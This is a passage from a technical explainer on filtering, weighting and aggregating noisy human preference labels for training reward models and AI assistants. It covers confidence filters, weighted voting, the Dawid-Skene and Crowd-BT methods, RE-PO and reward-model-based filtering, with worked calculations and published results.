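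NVIDIA's filter for *HelpSteer2-Preference* also relied on the grades, which ran from −3 to 3 with no zero. The team kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pair if their grades spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs. It then averaged and rounded the three grades and dropped every pair that came out at zero, which removed 22% of the remainder. The team describes the pairs dropped in this second step as low-confidence preferences.

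Together, the two steps remove every pair on which the three retained workers disagreed about the winner. If three grades point in different directions but span no more than two points, they must all be −1 or 1, and their average rounds to zero. A pair that all three workers called "slightly better" in the same direction stays in, however unsure they were. In 2025, Wang and colleagues applied the same steps to the larger successor dataset. They released the zero-rated pairs but left them out of reward-model training.

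The NVIDIA team also tried using the grades as weights, multiplying the ordinary penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This is like showing the strongest labels to the reward model three times. The model trained this way scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. The plain version and one with Meta's margins both scored 91.5.

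That is some evidence for weighting, but it isn't strong. The difference is about one comparison in 80, and seven months later Wang and colleagues called RewardBench unsuitable for evaluating the best reward models, partly because formatting reveals some of its answers. When the team trained assistants directly on the pairs, the three methods scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on a test called Arena Hard, where the margin of error was nearly three points. *HelpSteer2-Preference* still describes the weighted version as the best and concludes that modelling preference strength is important, which is more than those scores support.

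It is unclear what the leading laboratories do now. Chalkidis found that developers document their use of preference data much better than their filtering of it, and the Llama 3 paper is more than two years old.

### When dropping unsure labels pays

Dropping labels raises the average accuracy of the rest but leaves fewer of them. A rough calculation shows which effect is larger. Suppose n labels all bear on the same question, and each is right with probability a. Count a right label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The expected total is n(2a − 1), while chance moves the total up or down by roughly √n. Dividing the first by the second and squaring gives

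signal = n(2a − 1)²

A label with accuracy a carries signal in proportion to (2a − 1)², which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a label that is always right. A 60% accurate label therefore carries a ninth as much signal as an 80% accurate one.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels, and workers were sure of 600 of them. If the sure labels are 80% accurate and the unsure ones 55%, the average is 70%. The signal, which is the number of labels times the square of the share correct minus the share wrong, is 1,000 × 0.4², or 160. Dropping the unsure labels raises it to 600 × 0.6², or 216. But if the accuracies are 72% and 68%, dropping the unsure labels cuts the signal from about 166 to 116, even though workers were right about which labels were better.

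The break-even point depends on f, the share of labels that workers were sure of. Dropping the others pays only if

(lean of unsure labels) / (lean of sure labels) < √f / (1 + √f)

With f at 60%, the right-hand side is 0.44, so if sure labels are 80% accurate, the developer should drop the unsure ones only when their accuracy is below about 63%. The right-hand side never exceeds one half, so by this measure unsure labels are always worth keeping if their accuracy is at least half as far above 50% as that of the sure labels. In this example, that means an accuracy of 65% or higher.

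Developers rarely know these accuracies, but they can estimate them from agreement between workers, under the same assumptions as in the first section. The signal in each label equals twice the agreement rate minus one. If workers agree on 68% of the pairs that both were sure of, each of those labels has a signal of about 0.36, which implies 80% accuracy.

### Giving unsure labels less weight

A developer who knows how accurate each group is can do better by keeping every label and weighting it by its lean. The signals from the two groups then add up. The next table compares the three choices for 600 sure labels and 400 unsure ones.

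| Accuracy, sure and unsure | Keep all equally | Drop the unsure | Weight by lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 55% | 160 | 216 | 220 |
| 80% and 65% | 230 | 216 | 252 |
| 72% and 68% | 166 | 116 | 168 |

Weighting is never worse than the other two if the weights are right. Its advantage is largest in the middle row, where the unsure labels are clearly worse but still useful. In the first row the filter does almost as well, and in the last row ignoring confidence does just as well.

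A weight that suits one dataset can be wrong for another. For the data in the first row, an unsure label should get a sixth of the weight of a sure one. Using that weight on the data in the last row would give a signal of 136, which is worse than treating all labels equally but better than dropping 400 of them.

Meta's figures give a rough idea of how the laboratories' rules compare. The final Llama 2 reward model for helpfulness matched workers on 80.7% of pairs in the top grade, then 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7% in the lower ones. Suppose these were the accuracies of the labels themselves, and the grades made up 10, 30, 35 and 25% of the data, a mix that fits the model's overall match rate of 63%. For 1,000 labels,

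- keeping everything gives a signal of 71
- dropping the lowest grade, as Anthropic did, gives 79
- dropping the two lowest grades, as Meta did for Llama 3, gives 69
- weighting every label by its lean gives 93

These numbers probably overstate the filters' benefit. The match rates reflect the reward model's mistakes as well as the workers', and the model is likely to make more mistakes on close pairs, so the low-grade labels are probably more accurate than the calculation assumes. NVIDIA's weights of 1, 2 and 3 are, however, close to the ratio of the leans implied by Meta's top three grades (1 to 1.6 to 2.8), although the two companies used different workers and scales.

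An AI model's estimate can also replace the worker's own confidence. *PORT* (2026) down-weights pairs that the model being trained separates poorly. In its tests, the model fitted clearly separated pairs much faster than close ones, so the weights did shift training towards the clear pairs. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model labelled Anthropic's data. Training a larger model on the most confident 30% of these labels gave an average accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 66.7% using all of them and 65.7% using the human labels.

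### Whether workers know when they are wrong

Dropping unsure labels only requires that sure labels be sufficiently more accurate than unsure ones. Down-weighting them also requires knowing how much more accurate the sure labels are. If workers are well calibrated, labels they mark as 80% confident will be right 80% of the time, so the developer can base the weights on their stated confidence. Otherwise, the developer can measure how accurate the labels at each confidence level are on a sample and set the weights from that.

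There is fairly good evidence for ranking labels by self-reported confidence. *Llama 2* reports that workers agreed with each other more often on pairs with distinct answers than on pairs with similar ones, and that the reward model matched workers' choices less often at each step down the scale. The drop was steeper for safety than for helpfulness, from 94.3% in the top grade to 55.3% in the bottom one.

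Grades also match other judgements by the same people. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, workers rated each answer separately for helpfulness before comparing the two, and the difference in ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference. In 93% of the strongest preferences, the ratings differed by three or four points on a five-point scale. Workers therefore used the grades consistently to express strength, but they may still have been wrong, since a worker who misjudged an answer when rating it would probably misjudge it again when comparing.

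The same dataset gives slight evidence that weak preferences are more easily swayed by irrelevant factors. Among pairs judged "slightly better" overall, the second answer won 25% more often than the first, compared with only 6% more often for the stronger grades. The team suggests that people may favour the answer they read last, or that better models may have written more of the second answers. The latter explanation fits this pattern poorly, since better answers should have won more of the strong preferences too.

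The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to testing individual workers directly, with match rates of 74% after "much better" and 59% after "slightly better". If the two choices were independent, the signal per label would be 0.48 for "much better" and 0.18 for "slightly better". The weaker labels would then lean about 61% as strongly as the stronger ones, which is above the one-half limit, so dropping them would lose information. The test was too small to settle this, and the scale had an "about the same" option, which will have taken many doubtful pairs out of the "slightly better" group.

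The results support dropping labels that workers call a toss-up and keeping those they mark "slightly better", with a lower weight if possible. In Meta's data, the lowest grade had a lean of only 0.09, about 15% of the top grade's. The "slightly better" grade is harder to judge because its lean was about a third of the top grade's in Meta's data, but the repeat test suggests it could be much higher.

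Stated probabilities have had less testing. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked 90 crowd workers to compare five writers: four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and one human. The average probabilities reproduced all five results the researchers expected, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. Ratings from one to five reproduced only two. But the comparison favoured probabilities, because workers read five stories by each writer before giving them, but rated only the first story. It is also hard to tell from averages over 90 people whether one person's stated probabilities are accurate.

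In a second, less encouraging experiment, 60 workers compared images that the image generator DALL-E made from ordinary prompts with images it made from the same prompts in scrambled word order. Each worker stated the chance that the first set was better and, separately, the chance that the second set was better. The two numbers should add up to 100%. The researchers excluded workers whose numbers totaled more than 110% on any of four comparisons, who weren't native English speakers, or who had submitted more than once. That left only 29 of the 60.

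The remaining workers gave more decisive and more consistent answers, so the screen probably removed people who were confused or careless. But it checks only for totals that are too high, so someone who answers 30% both times passes. Someone who always answers 100% and 0% also passes, however often they are wrong. The screen tests consistency, as a repeated pair does, so it can miss workers who are consistent but badly overconfident.

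People in the experiment also showed signs of overconfidence. They generally became more certain as they saw more images, which is reasonable, but those who had seen just one image from each source were surprisingly certain too. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think these people failed to imagine how much images from a single source could vary.

Measuring calibration requires asking workers for a probability on a single pair of AI answers and checking it against a known correct answer, which none of these studies did. A developer can do this with golden questions by comparing workers' average stated confidence with the share they get right. If a well-calibrated worker answers 50 questions at 90% confidence, the share they get right will typically differ from 90% by about four percentage points by chance. But golden questions are easy by design, and workers who are well calibrated on them may still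 be overconfident on close pairs.

### What a filter can do to the data

Dropping unsure labels gives more influence to workers who claim to be sure. Suppose two workers label 500 pairs each. One is 80% accurate and reports confidence honestly, marking half the labels as sure (90% accurate) and half as unsure (70% accurate). The other is 60% accurate and marks everything as sure. Together their labels are 70% accurate, with a signal of 160. Dropping the unsure labels leaves 250 from the better worker and all 500 from the worse one. Accuracy is still 70%, but the signal falls to 120 and the worse worker now supplies two thirds of the data. Weighting by grade has the same problem, because an overconfident worker's mistakes get triple weight.

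Whole groups of workers can differ in this way. Wang and colleagues found that grades for general, science and programming questions clustered around "better" for one answer or the other, while grades for multilingual questions clustered around zero. Different companies had supplied the workers, and one may have trained its people to give firmer judgements. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, with smaller differences between the answers. Applying Llama 3's rule to this data would remove a much larger share of the multilingual labels, leaving the reward model with even less data in the languages where it already had the least.

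One remedy is to compare confidence only within the same worker's labels, so the developer might drop each person's least certain tenth instead of everything below a fixed grade. Kaufmann and colleagues do something similar with response times, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Some workers are quicker than others, so the method sorts each worker's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83% as much data. The response times were simulated too, and real ones also depend on the length of the answers and whether the worker took a break.

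Asking about confidence can also lead workers to overstate it. If they learn that unsure labels earn less or count against them, they have a reason to rate every answer they prefer as "significantly better". A developer who wants honest reports needs to pay as much for unsure labels as for confident ones, or use a payment rule that rewards accurate confidence.

Dropping unsure labels also removes close pairs from training, and a close pair is informative even when no single label on it is reliable. Suppose 100 people judge the same pair. Of the 70 who choose A, 40 are sure, and of the 30 who choose B, 5 are sure. All the labels together imply a score gap of 0.85 in A's favour. The sure labels alone split 40 to 5, which implies a gap of 2.1. The reward model would learn that A is far better, when the right conclusion is that A is somewhat better and many people disagree.

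This gets worse as assistants improve. Over the 14 batches of labels that Meta collected for Llama 2, the share of pairs in the lowest grade rose sharply, because workers increasingly had to choose between two good answers. A fixed filter therefore discards a growing share of the labels the developer pays for. If it removes 25% of labels at first and 60% later, the cost of each remaining label nearly doubles.

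The discarded pairs may also be the ones that matter most. Meta had this problem with a different kind of filter when preparing programming examples for Llama 3. An earlier version of the model scored each example for correctness and style, and the team kept only those with full marks. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. The team fixed this by revising answers to the hardest problems until they passed. A confidence filter could do similar damage, since workers are likely to be least sure about the hardest questions.

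For some Llama 3 prompts, Meta also had workers improve the answer they had chosen, either by editing it or by giving the model feedback. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* ranks the edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. Even when the original two answers were nearly equal, the edited version could provide a clearer comparison on the same prompt. Improving an answer takes much longer than clicking on one, though, and it only works if the worker can make the answer better.

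## Combining several workers' labels and weighting reliable workers

A worker who is wrong without knowing it will get through a confidence filter. Asking several people to judge the same pair can correct such a mistake, as long as the others don't make it too. The simplest way to combine their labels is a majority vote.

### Majority vote

Suppose three workers judge a pair of responses independently and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such workers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Going from one worker to three therefore adds 8.4 percentage points, but going from three to five adds only 5.3.

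In OpenAI's 2020 summary project, using the most common choice of three workers raised agreement from 72% to 77%, according to Gooding and Mansoor's *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

The calculation assumes that workers make independent mistakes. Workers might instead each be right 80% of the time on three quarters of the pairs, but only 40% of the time on the rest, which contain something that misleads most people, such as a convincing link that doesn't work. Individual accuracy would still average 70%, but a majority vote would reach 76% with three workers and 79% with five. Its accuracy would peak at about 80% with eleven workers, then fall towards 75% as more were added, because a large enough crowd gets nearly every misleading pair wrong.

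### Weighting votes by reliability

A majority vote also gives careless workers' labels the same weight as careful workers' labels. If one worker is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the two weaker workers.

The best weights follow from probability theory. Before anyone votes, let A and B be equally likely to be the better answer. A worker with accuracy a chooses A with probability a if A is better, and with probability 1 − a if B is better. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in A's favour by a/(1 − a), and a vote for B divides them by the same number. If errors are independent, these factors multiply across workers. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote counts

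weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

The 90% worker's vote has a weight of 2.20, and each 60% worker's vote has a weight of 0.41. It would take six 60% workers to outvote the 90% worker, so with only two, the weighted result always matches the 90% worker's label and is right 90% of the time. The weaker workers' votes still help estimate whether a particular label is right. The probability is 95% if both agree with the strong worker and 80% if both disagree.

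A worker who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other answer. The previous section used the lean, 2a − 1, as a weight, which is nearly proportional to this weight for accuracies up to about 75%.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

The developer could measure each worker's accuracy with golden questions, but those are scarce. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating accuracy from the ordinary labels alone, based on who agrees with whom.

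The three workers above show why this is possible. The 90% worker agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while the two 60% workers agree with each other only 52% of the time. For any two workers with independent errors,

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The three agreement rates give values of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Without knowing any correct answers, we can multiply the two values that involve the strong worker and divide by the third to get (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so a₁ is 90%.

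With many workers who each label different pairs, the Dawid-Skene method gets there by repetition:

1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy from how often they match the guesses.
3. Use those accuracies to calculate how likely each answer is to be the better one.
4. Estimate the accuracies again from these probabilities, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

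For example, three workers might have estimated accuracies of 85%, 70% and 60% after step 2. If the first chooses A and the other two choose B, the majority favours B, but step 3 gives A a 62% chance of being better. Step 4 then credits the first worker with 0.62 of a correct label and the others with 0.38 each.

The full method estimates more than one accuracy per worker. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference labels that can be A, B or a tie. It estimates how often each worker gives each label when the truth is A, when it is B and when it is a tie. If a worker avoids choosing by calling everything a tie, whatever the truth is, that worker's ties carry little information.

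The method has trouble when most workers are wrong, because it assumes that people who side with the majority are reliable and gives them more weight. Baba explains in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* that it therefore often fails on tasks that need specialist knowledge. Baba and colleagues address this by treating each worker's answers to several questions as a single vote. Two people who guess on three questions with two options each give the same three answers 12.5% of the time, whereas two experts who are each 90% accurate do so 55% of the time. The experts' set of answers can therefore get the most votes even when guessers outnumber them. Voting this way doesn't correct a mistake that most people share.

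Workers who happen to get harder pairs can also look worse than they are. Huang and colleagues argue that their scores already allow for this, but that is only partly true, since the model gives a worker the same error rates on close pairs as on obvious ones. A variant known as GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, adds a number for how easy each item is:

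P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

A worker with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 60% of the time when the easiness is 0.2.

Estimates are also unreliable for workers who have labelled little. Huang and colleagues traced most of their lowest scores to workers with very few labels. A worker who is 70% accurate will get five or fewer labels right out of ten about 15% of the time, which would reduce their weight to zero or below. One fix is to start each worker's estimate at the group average. If that average is 70%, adding 20 imaginary labels, 14 of them right, to a record of five out of ten gives an estimate of 63% instead of 50%.

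### Comparisons that share a set of scores

Dawid-Skene treats every pair as a separate question, so it learns almost nothing about a worker from pairs that nobody else judged. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, avoided this with Crowd-BT, which adds worker accuracy to the Bradley-Terry model. All comparisons feed into one set of scores, and each label is checked against scores that come partly from other people's comparisons of the same items. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, then

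P(worker chooses A) = aP + (1 − a)(1 − P)

When A leads by 2 points, P is 88%, and a worker with a = 0.9 chooses A 80% of the time, as does a worker with a commitment level of η = 0.8 in the earlier model. In general, a = (1 + η)/2, so estimating a is equivalent to estimating how often a worker pays attention.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 comparisons in which 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read. The 491 texts had known grade levels. Crowd-BT put 70% of pairs in the right order, compared with 68% for plain Bradley-Terry. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores did worst, at 67%, probably because it treats a 3–2 split like a unanimous vote. The gains were small, but most of these workers were already good.

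Weighting helped more in simulations with less accurate workers. When their average accuracy was 67%, Crowd-BT ordered 87% of pairs correctly, compared with 80% for plain Bradley-Terry. When the average was 33%, so that most workers tended to choose the wrong answer, Crowd-BT ordered only 11% correctly if it initially treated every worker as reliable. Starting from each worker's results on five golden questions raised this to 90%. Known answers help because it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the majority is right.

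### Adding the workers' own confidence

*Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores* (Oyama, Baba and colleagues, 2013) extends the Dawid-Skene model to use workers' self-reported confidence without assuming it is accurate. The extended model estimates how often each worker claims to be sure when their label is right and when it is wrong.

A worker might be right 70% of the time and claim to be sure on 70% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones. The sure labels are then 80% accurate and the unsure ones 54%. If another worker who is right 70% of the time claims to be sure on 95% of both correct and wrong labels, their labels are 70% accurate either way, so the claim has no effect. Using these accuracies to weight labels keeps overconfident workers from gaining too much influence, as they do under a simple confidence filter.

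The team asked 100 workers on Mechanical Turk to identify the birds in ten photographs, choosing between two names for each and stating their confidence from 0 to 100. Workers' average confidence had a correlation of 0.455 with their accuracy, so it was informative but far from reliable. With 50 workers per photograph, a simple majority vote did as well as any model. With five, the model that accounted for each worker's confidence habits separately did much better than both majority voting and Dawid-Skene.

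In a second experiment, 42 people answered 120 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. With ten answers per question, majority voting again did about as well as the models that used confidence. With five, a simpler model, which assumed that everyone reported confidence in the same way, did best. Oyama and colleagues suggest that confidence varied less between these workers, so the detailed model had less to learn.

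Confidence is therefore most useful when there are few labels per item, as is usual with preference labels. But ten photographs is a very small sample, and all the questions had factual answers. The researchers also split each worker's confidence scores at their own median, which removed much of the difference between cautious and overconfident workers before the data went into the model.

### Weighting workers while training a model

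In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) used reliability weights to train simulated robots from preferences. They extended the three-worker agreement calculation to a whole crowd with a technique called the spectral meta-learner, which computes the weights directly from how workers' labels vary together, without repeated estimation.

They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, 100 of each size, with workers' error rates mostly between 15 and 40%. Weighted votes were more accurate than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points, and the advantage was larger when workers' accuracy varied more. They then trained robots with labels from two of the crowds. In one crowd, weighting made the labels about four points more accurate and improved the robots' performance in all three movement tasks. With the other crowd, it made little difference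 to performance. Everyone in these crowds labelled every pair, which would be far too expensive for most preference data.

In another test, 11 simulated people wanted the robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the smaller group's weights fell below about zero, so their votes would have counted against what they wanted. Chhan and colleagues propose using the weights to find such groups, but a developer who looks only at the combined label would mistake a different preference for an error.

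A newer method, RE-PO, which was first called LCPO, estimates reliability while an assistant is training and needs only one label per pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the assistant itself as the second opinion. Let p be the probability that the assistant, at its current stage of training, gives to the worker's choice, and let a be the worker's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is right is

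w = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

After each label, RE-PO moves p towards w, whereas ordinary training moves it towards 100%. For a worker with reliability a = 0.9, w is 99% when the assistant strongly agrees with the label (p = 88%) and 55% when it disagrees equally strongly (p = 12%). On such a pair, one wrong label cancels about four right ones, compared with about seven in ordinary training. RE-PO then updates the worker's reliability to the average w of their labels. In practice, the team starts every worker at 0.9 and adjusts the figure slightly after each batch.

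This method is circular because it uses the assistant to judge the workers whose labels are meant to train it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail if the assistant starts with badly wrong preferences. Workers will look unreliable if they disagree with the assistant because they know more, and reliable if they share its bias toward long answers.

The team tested RE-PO with four training methods and two small open models, using AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Scores rose in all eight combinations, by up to seven points. The largest gain came with direct preference optimisation on the Mistral model, where the win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. That gain depended heavily on the settings. With an initial reliability of 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9, the win rate was only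 about 31%. The team used the best-scoring settings for its main results, which probably overstate how well the method would work on a new problem.

RE-PO did find some plainly bad labels. One prompt asked only for the number of a topic category. The preferred answer gave the right number but then invented and answered further questions, while the rejected one added only a short explanation. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that this label was right.

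The main datasets didn't identify individual workers, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one person's. They also trained on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 identified people and which Huang and colleagues used for their version of Dawid-Skene. The next table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the same base model, Llama 3 8B, trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation.

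| Study | Treatment of the labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Ordinary training | 36.7% |
| Cao and colleagues | RE-PO | 41.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Equal votes | 35.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Equal votes, least confident labels removed | 36.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Dawid-Skene | 37.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Dawid-Skene, with contested pairs down-weighted | 38.3% |

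Estimating reliability beat the confidence filter here. On Arena-Hard, a test with harder questions, the filter did better, gaining 1.5 points, about half of the full method's 2.9. Results were mixed with a stronger base model, Qwen2.5 7B, whose Arena-Hard scores fell slightly with two of the three training methods.

The gains may not have come from knowing which workers were reliable. Dawid-Skene classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, and Huang and colleagues left the ties out of training, so some of the benefit may come from dropping close pairs. They also reported gains on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, which has no worker identities. They treated each position in the list of labels as one worker, although different people may have filled the same position on different pairs. Cao and colleagues also saw gains on data without worker identities. A fairer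 test would use the same data to compare separate reliability estimates for each worker with a single estimate for all workers.

### More labels per pair or more pairs

Money spent on labeling a pair again could instead pay for labeling a new pair. By the signal measure from the previous section, three 70% accurate labels on different pairs have a total signal of 3 × 0.4², or 0.48. If all three labels are on one pair, their majority is 78% accurate and has a signal of 0.32, a third less. With 90% accurate workers the loss is more than half, so repeated labeling is least worthwhile when workers are accurate.

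Chen and colleagues simulated this choice with 4,000 labels on pairs drawn from 100 items. The table shows the share of pairs each method ordered correctly.

| Use of 4,000 labels | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, one label each | 85% | 95% |
| 400 pairs, ten labels each | 80% | 89% |
| 200 pairs, twenty labels each | 75% | 80% |

Using more pairs gave clearly better results, and Crowd-BT estimated workers' accuracy almost equally well in all three cases. But in the first case each item appeared in about 80 comparisons, which made it easy to check one worker against others. Most answers in preference data appear in only one or a few comparisons, so a reward model has to apply what it learns from one prompt to another.

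Chen and colleagues also let an algorithm choose which worker should judge which pair next. On the reading data, it reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labels. That is an accuracy of only about 63%, and a random order would get 50%.

Repeated labels also show which pairs people agree on, but a 2023 Google study by Gooding and Mansoor, now mainly of historical interest, suggests that it is a mistake to train only on those pairs. They drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summary data: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture and a random sample. They then trained a reward model on each set. The mixture produced the most accurate model, and the lowest-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate.

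High-agreement pairs tend to be easy, so they may teach a reward model only obvious differences. The model trained on them matched experts' ratings of factual consistency well, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but was weaker on whether a summary included the important points (0.51, compared with 0.74 for the model trained on the mixture). These differences may be partly chance, because the random sample had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixture, yet the model trained on it had a correlation of 0.69 for consistency, compared with 0.35 for the mixture.

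Neither Cao and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues compared different ways of spending the same money, so the newer work doesn't settle the budget question. RE-PO makes it easier to spread labels across many pairs, because it can estimate reliability without repeated labels on the same pair. A reasonable plan is to get one label for most training pairs and several for a small shared sample, which gives an independent check on the reliability estimates. The developer also has to record who gave each label, which many public datasets leave out.

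## Filtering and routing labels with AI models

Developers can check every label against an AI model even if they don't know who gave each label or have only a few labels from each person. RE-PO does this during training. A simpler approach is to run a reward model over the finished dataset before training and remove or change the labels that look doubtful.

### Close pairs and contradicted labels

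The reward model scores both answers in a pair. A label can look doubtful because the scores are too close to predict which answer people would prefer, or because the worker chose the answer with the lower score. The developer can drop such labels or give them less weight, and can also flip a label that conflicts with the scores.

Dropping pairs with small gaps and checking for labels that contradict the model catch different mistakes. Someone who clicks at random is wrong as often on clear pairs as on close ones, so dropping the close pairs doesn't reduce the share of random clicks. Checking for contradictions does reduce it, because about half of that person's labels on clear pairs will disagree with the model. A careful worker who can't tell two similar answers apart makes most of their mistakes on close pairs. Dropping those pairs removes these mistakes well, but checking for contradictions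 is less dependable because the model's own choices are least reliable on close pairs.

Contradictions are common. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran a reward model over five open preference datasets. In four of them, the answer marked as better got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. (Not all of these labels came from people, since GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback.)

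Suppose workers are right 75% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The workers and the model agree on 65% of pairs, and those labels are 92% accurate. On the remaining 35%, the workers are right only 43% of the time. Dropping the contradicted labels removes about a third of the data and raises accuracy from 75% to 92%. Flipping them keeps all the data but gives an accuracy of 80%, the same as the model's, because flipping every contradicted label replaces the workers' labels with the model's.

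Checking labels with a reward model relies heavily on the assumption that the model's errors are independent of the labelers' errors. This is doubtful because reward models learn from similar labels and pick up many of the same mistakes.

### How much harm noise does, and when filtering helps

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of bad labels by adding them deliberately. The three Google researchers trained a large reward model on real preference labels and treated its scores as the truth. A small language model then wrote pairs of answers to prompts from two datasets, OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. The large model's scores determined the correct label for each pair, and the researchers corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

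- flipping a fixed share of labels at random
- choosing labels with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that close pairs were wrong more often
- adding random errors to the scores before comparing them, to imitate an inaccurate reward model

The small model was trained on the corrupted labels with direct preference optimisation. Its win rate was the share of test prompts on which its answer scored higher than an answer from the same model before this training.

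In the study, adding noise reduced the win rate more when the labels were already noisy. Below 30% noise, another 10 percentage points reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. The same increase can reduce it by 30 points, a figure that is often cited, but losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only when noise was already above 40%. This makes sense because random mistakes largely cancel out in a big dataset until right labels barely outnumber wrong ones. At 40% noise, 100 labels still contain 20 more right ones than wrong ones, while at 50% the two are equal and the model can't learn anything from them. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm at 50%. Most estimates for real data are below 40%, including the 19 to 37% that Gao and colleagues cite for crowd workers on one benchmark, so most developers should expect the smaller losses.

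At the same noise rate, all three kinds of noise did similar harm, but filtering helped against only two of them. The filter calculated a Bradley-Terry probability from each pair's scores and dropped the pair if neither answer's probability reached a threshold. An 80% threshold, which requires a score gap of about 1.4, removed more than half the data but still consistently improved the win rate for the second and third kinds of noise. It didn't help against random flips, because they are as common on clear pairs as on close ones and the filter ignored whether the label agreed with the scores. A 99% threshold removed so much data that results got worse for every kind of noise.

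These results are close to a best case for filtering because the filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels and graded the results. A real developer has only an imperfect model. The study also didn't test a mixture of the three kinds of noise, which is what real workers produce.

### Keeping the pairs with the largest gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested a similar filter without a perfect model. They trained a reward model on all the labels and used it to calculate each pair's Preference Difference, the absolute gap between its two scores:

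PD = |score of answer 1 − score of answer 2|

They sorted the pairs by this number, kept the top 40 to 90%, and trained a second reward model on those. They used only the second model to train the assistant.

Their mathematical argument starts from the fact that most pairs have just one label. Let p be the share of people who would choose the preferred answer, and g the gap that the reward model gives in its favour. The training penalty from a single label for that answer differs from the average penalty over many people's labels by (1 − p) × g. Lin and colleagues square this difference, average it over the dataset and arrive at

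error = [variance of p + (1 − average p)²] × average of g²

The part in square brackets shrinks when p is high and varies little between pairs, which is the argument for keeping pairs with large, consistent gaps. However, the formula multiplies two averages as if p and g were unrelated, although a larger gap normally goes with a higher p. If the gaps match people's preferences exactly, (1 − p) × g is zero for an even pair, largest at a gap of about 1.3, and small again for very clear pairs. The argument therefore supports keeping very clear pairs, but it doesn't show that very close ones do harm.

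The experiments, which used Anthropic's data, are more persuasive. GPT-4 compared the trained assistants' answers with the ones that workers had preferred. The table gives the assistants' win rates with the best-performing subset in each case.

| Assistant | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
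| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained directly on pairs | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

In every comparison, scores were 5 to 11 points higher with filtered data than with all the data. Part of that gain comes from picking the best subset after seeing the test results. Mistral also scored 4.5 points higher with a random 60% of the data than with all of it, so scores evidently vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the filter.

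It is also unclear what the filter improved. The second reward model matched workers' choices on test pairs about as often as the first, but it gave larger gaps between the two responses' scores and so looked more certain. When the filter kept less than about half the data, the assistants mostly got worse. Lin and colleagues think the reward model was then learning an oversimplified version of people's preferences.

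Djuhera and colleagues ran into a related problem. They built a new dataset from their five sources by keeping only well-written prompts, dropping pairs where the reward model contradicted the label, and setting a minimum score for the preferred answer. The new dataset had 37% fewer pairs than TuluDPO, the best of the five. Training on it gave slightly better average scores on 14 benchmarks, but worse results in programming and in following precise instructions. Among the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, requests for information had fallen from 49% to 29% and reasoning problems from 19% to 6%.

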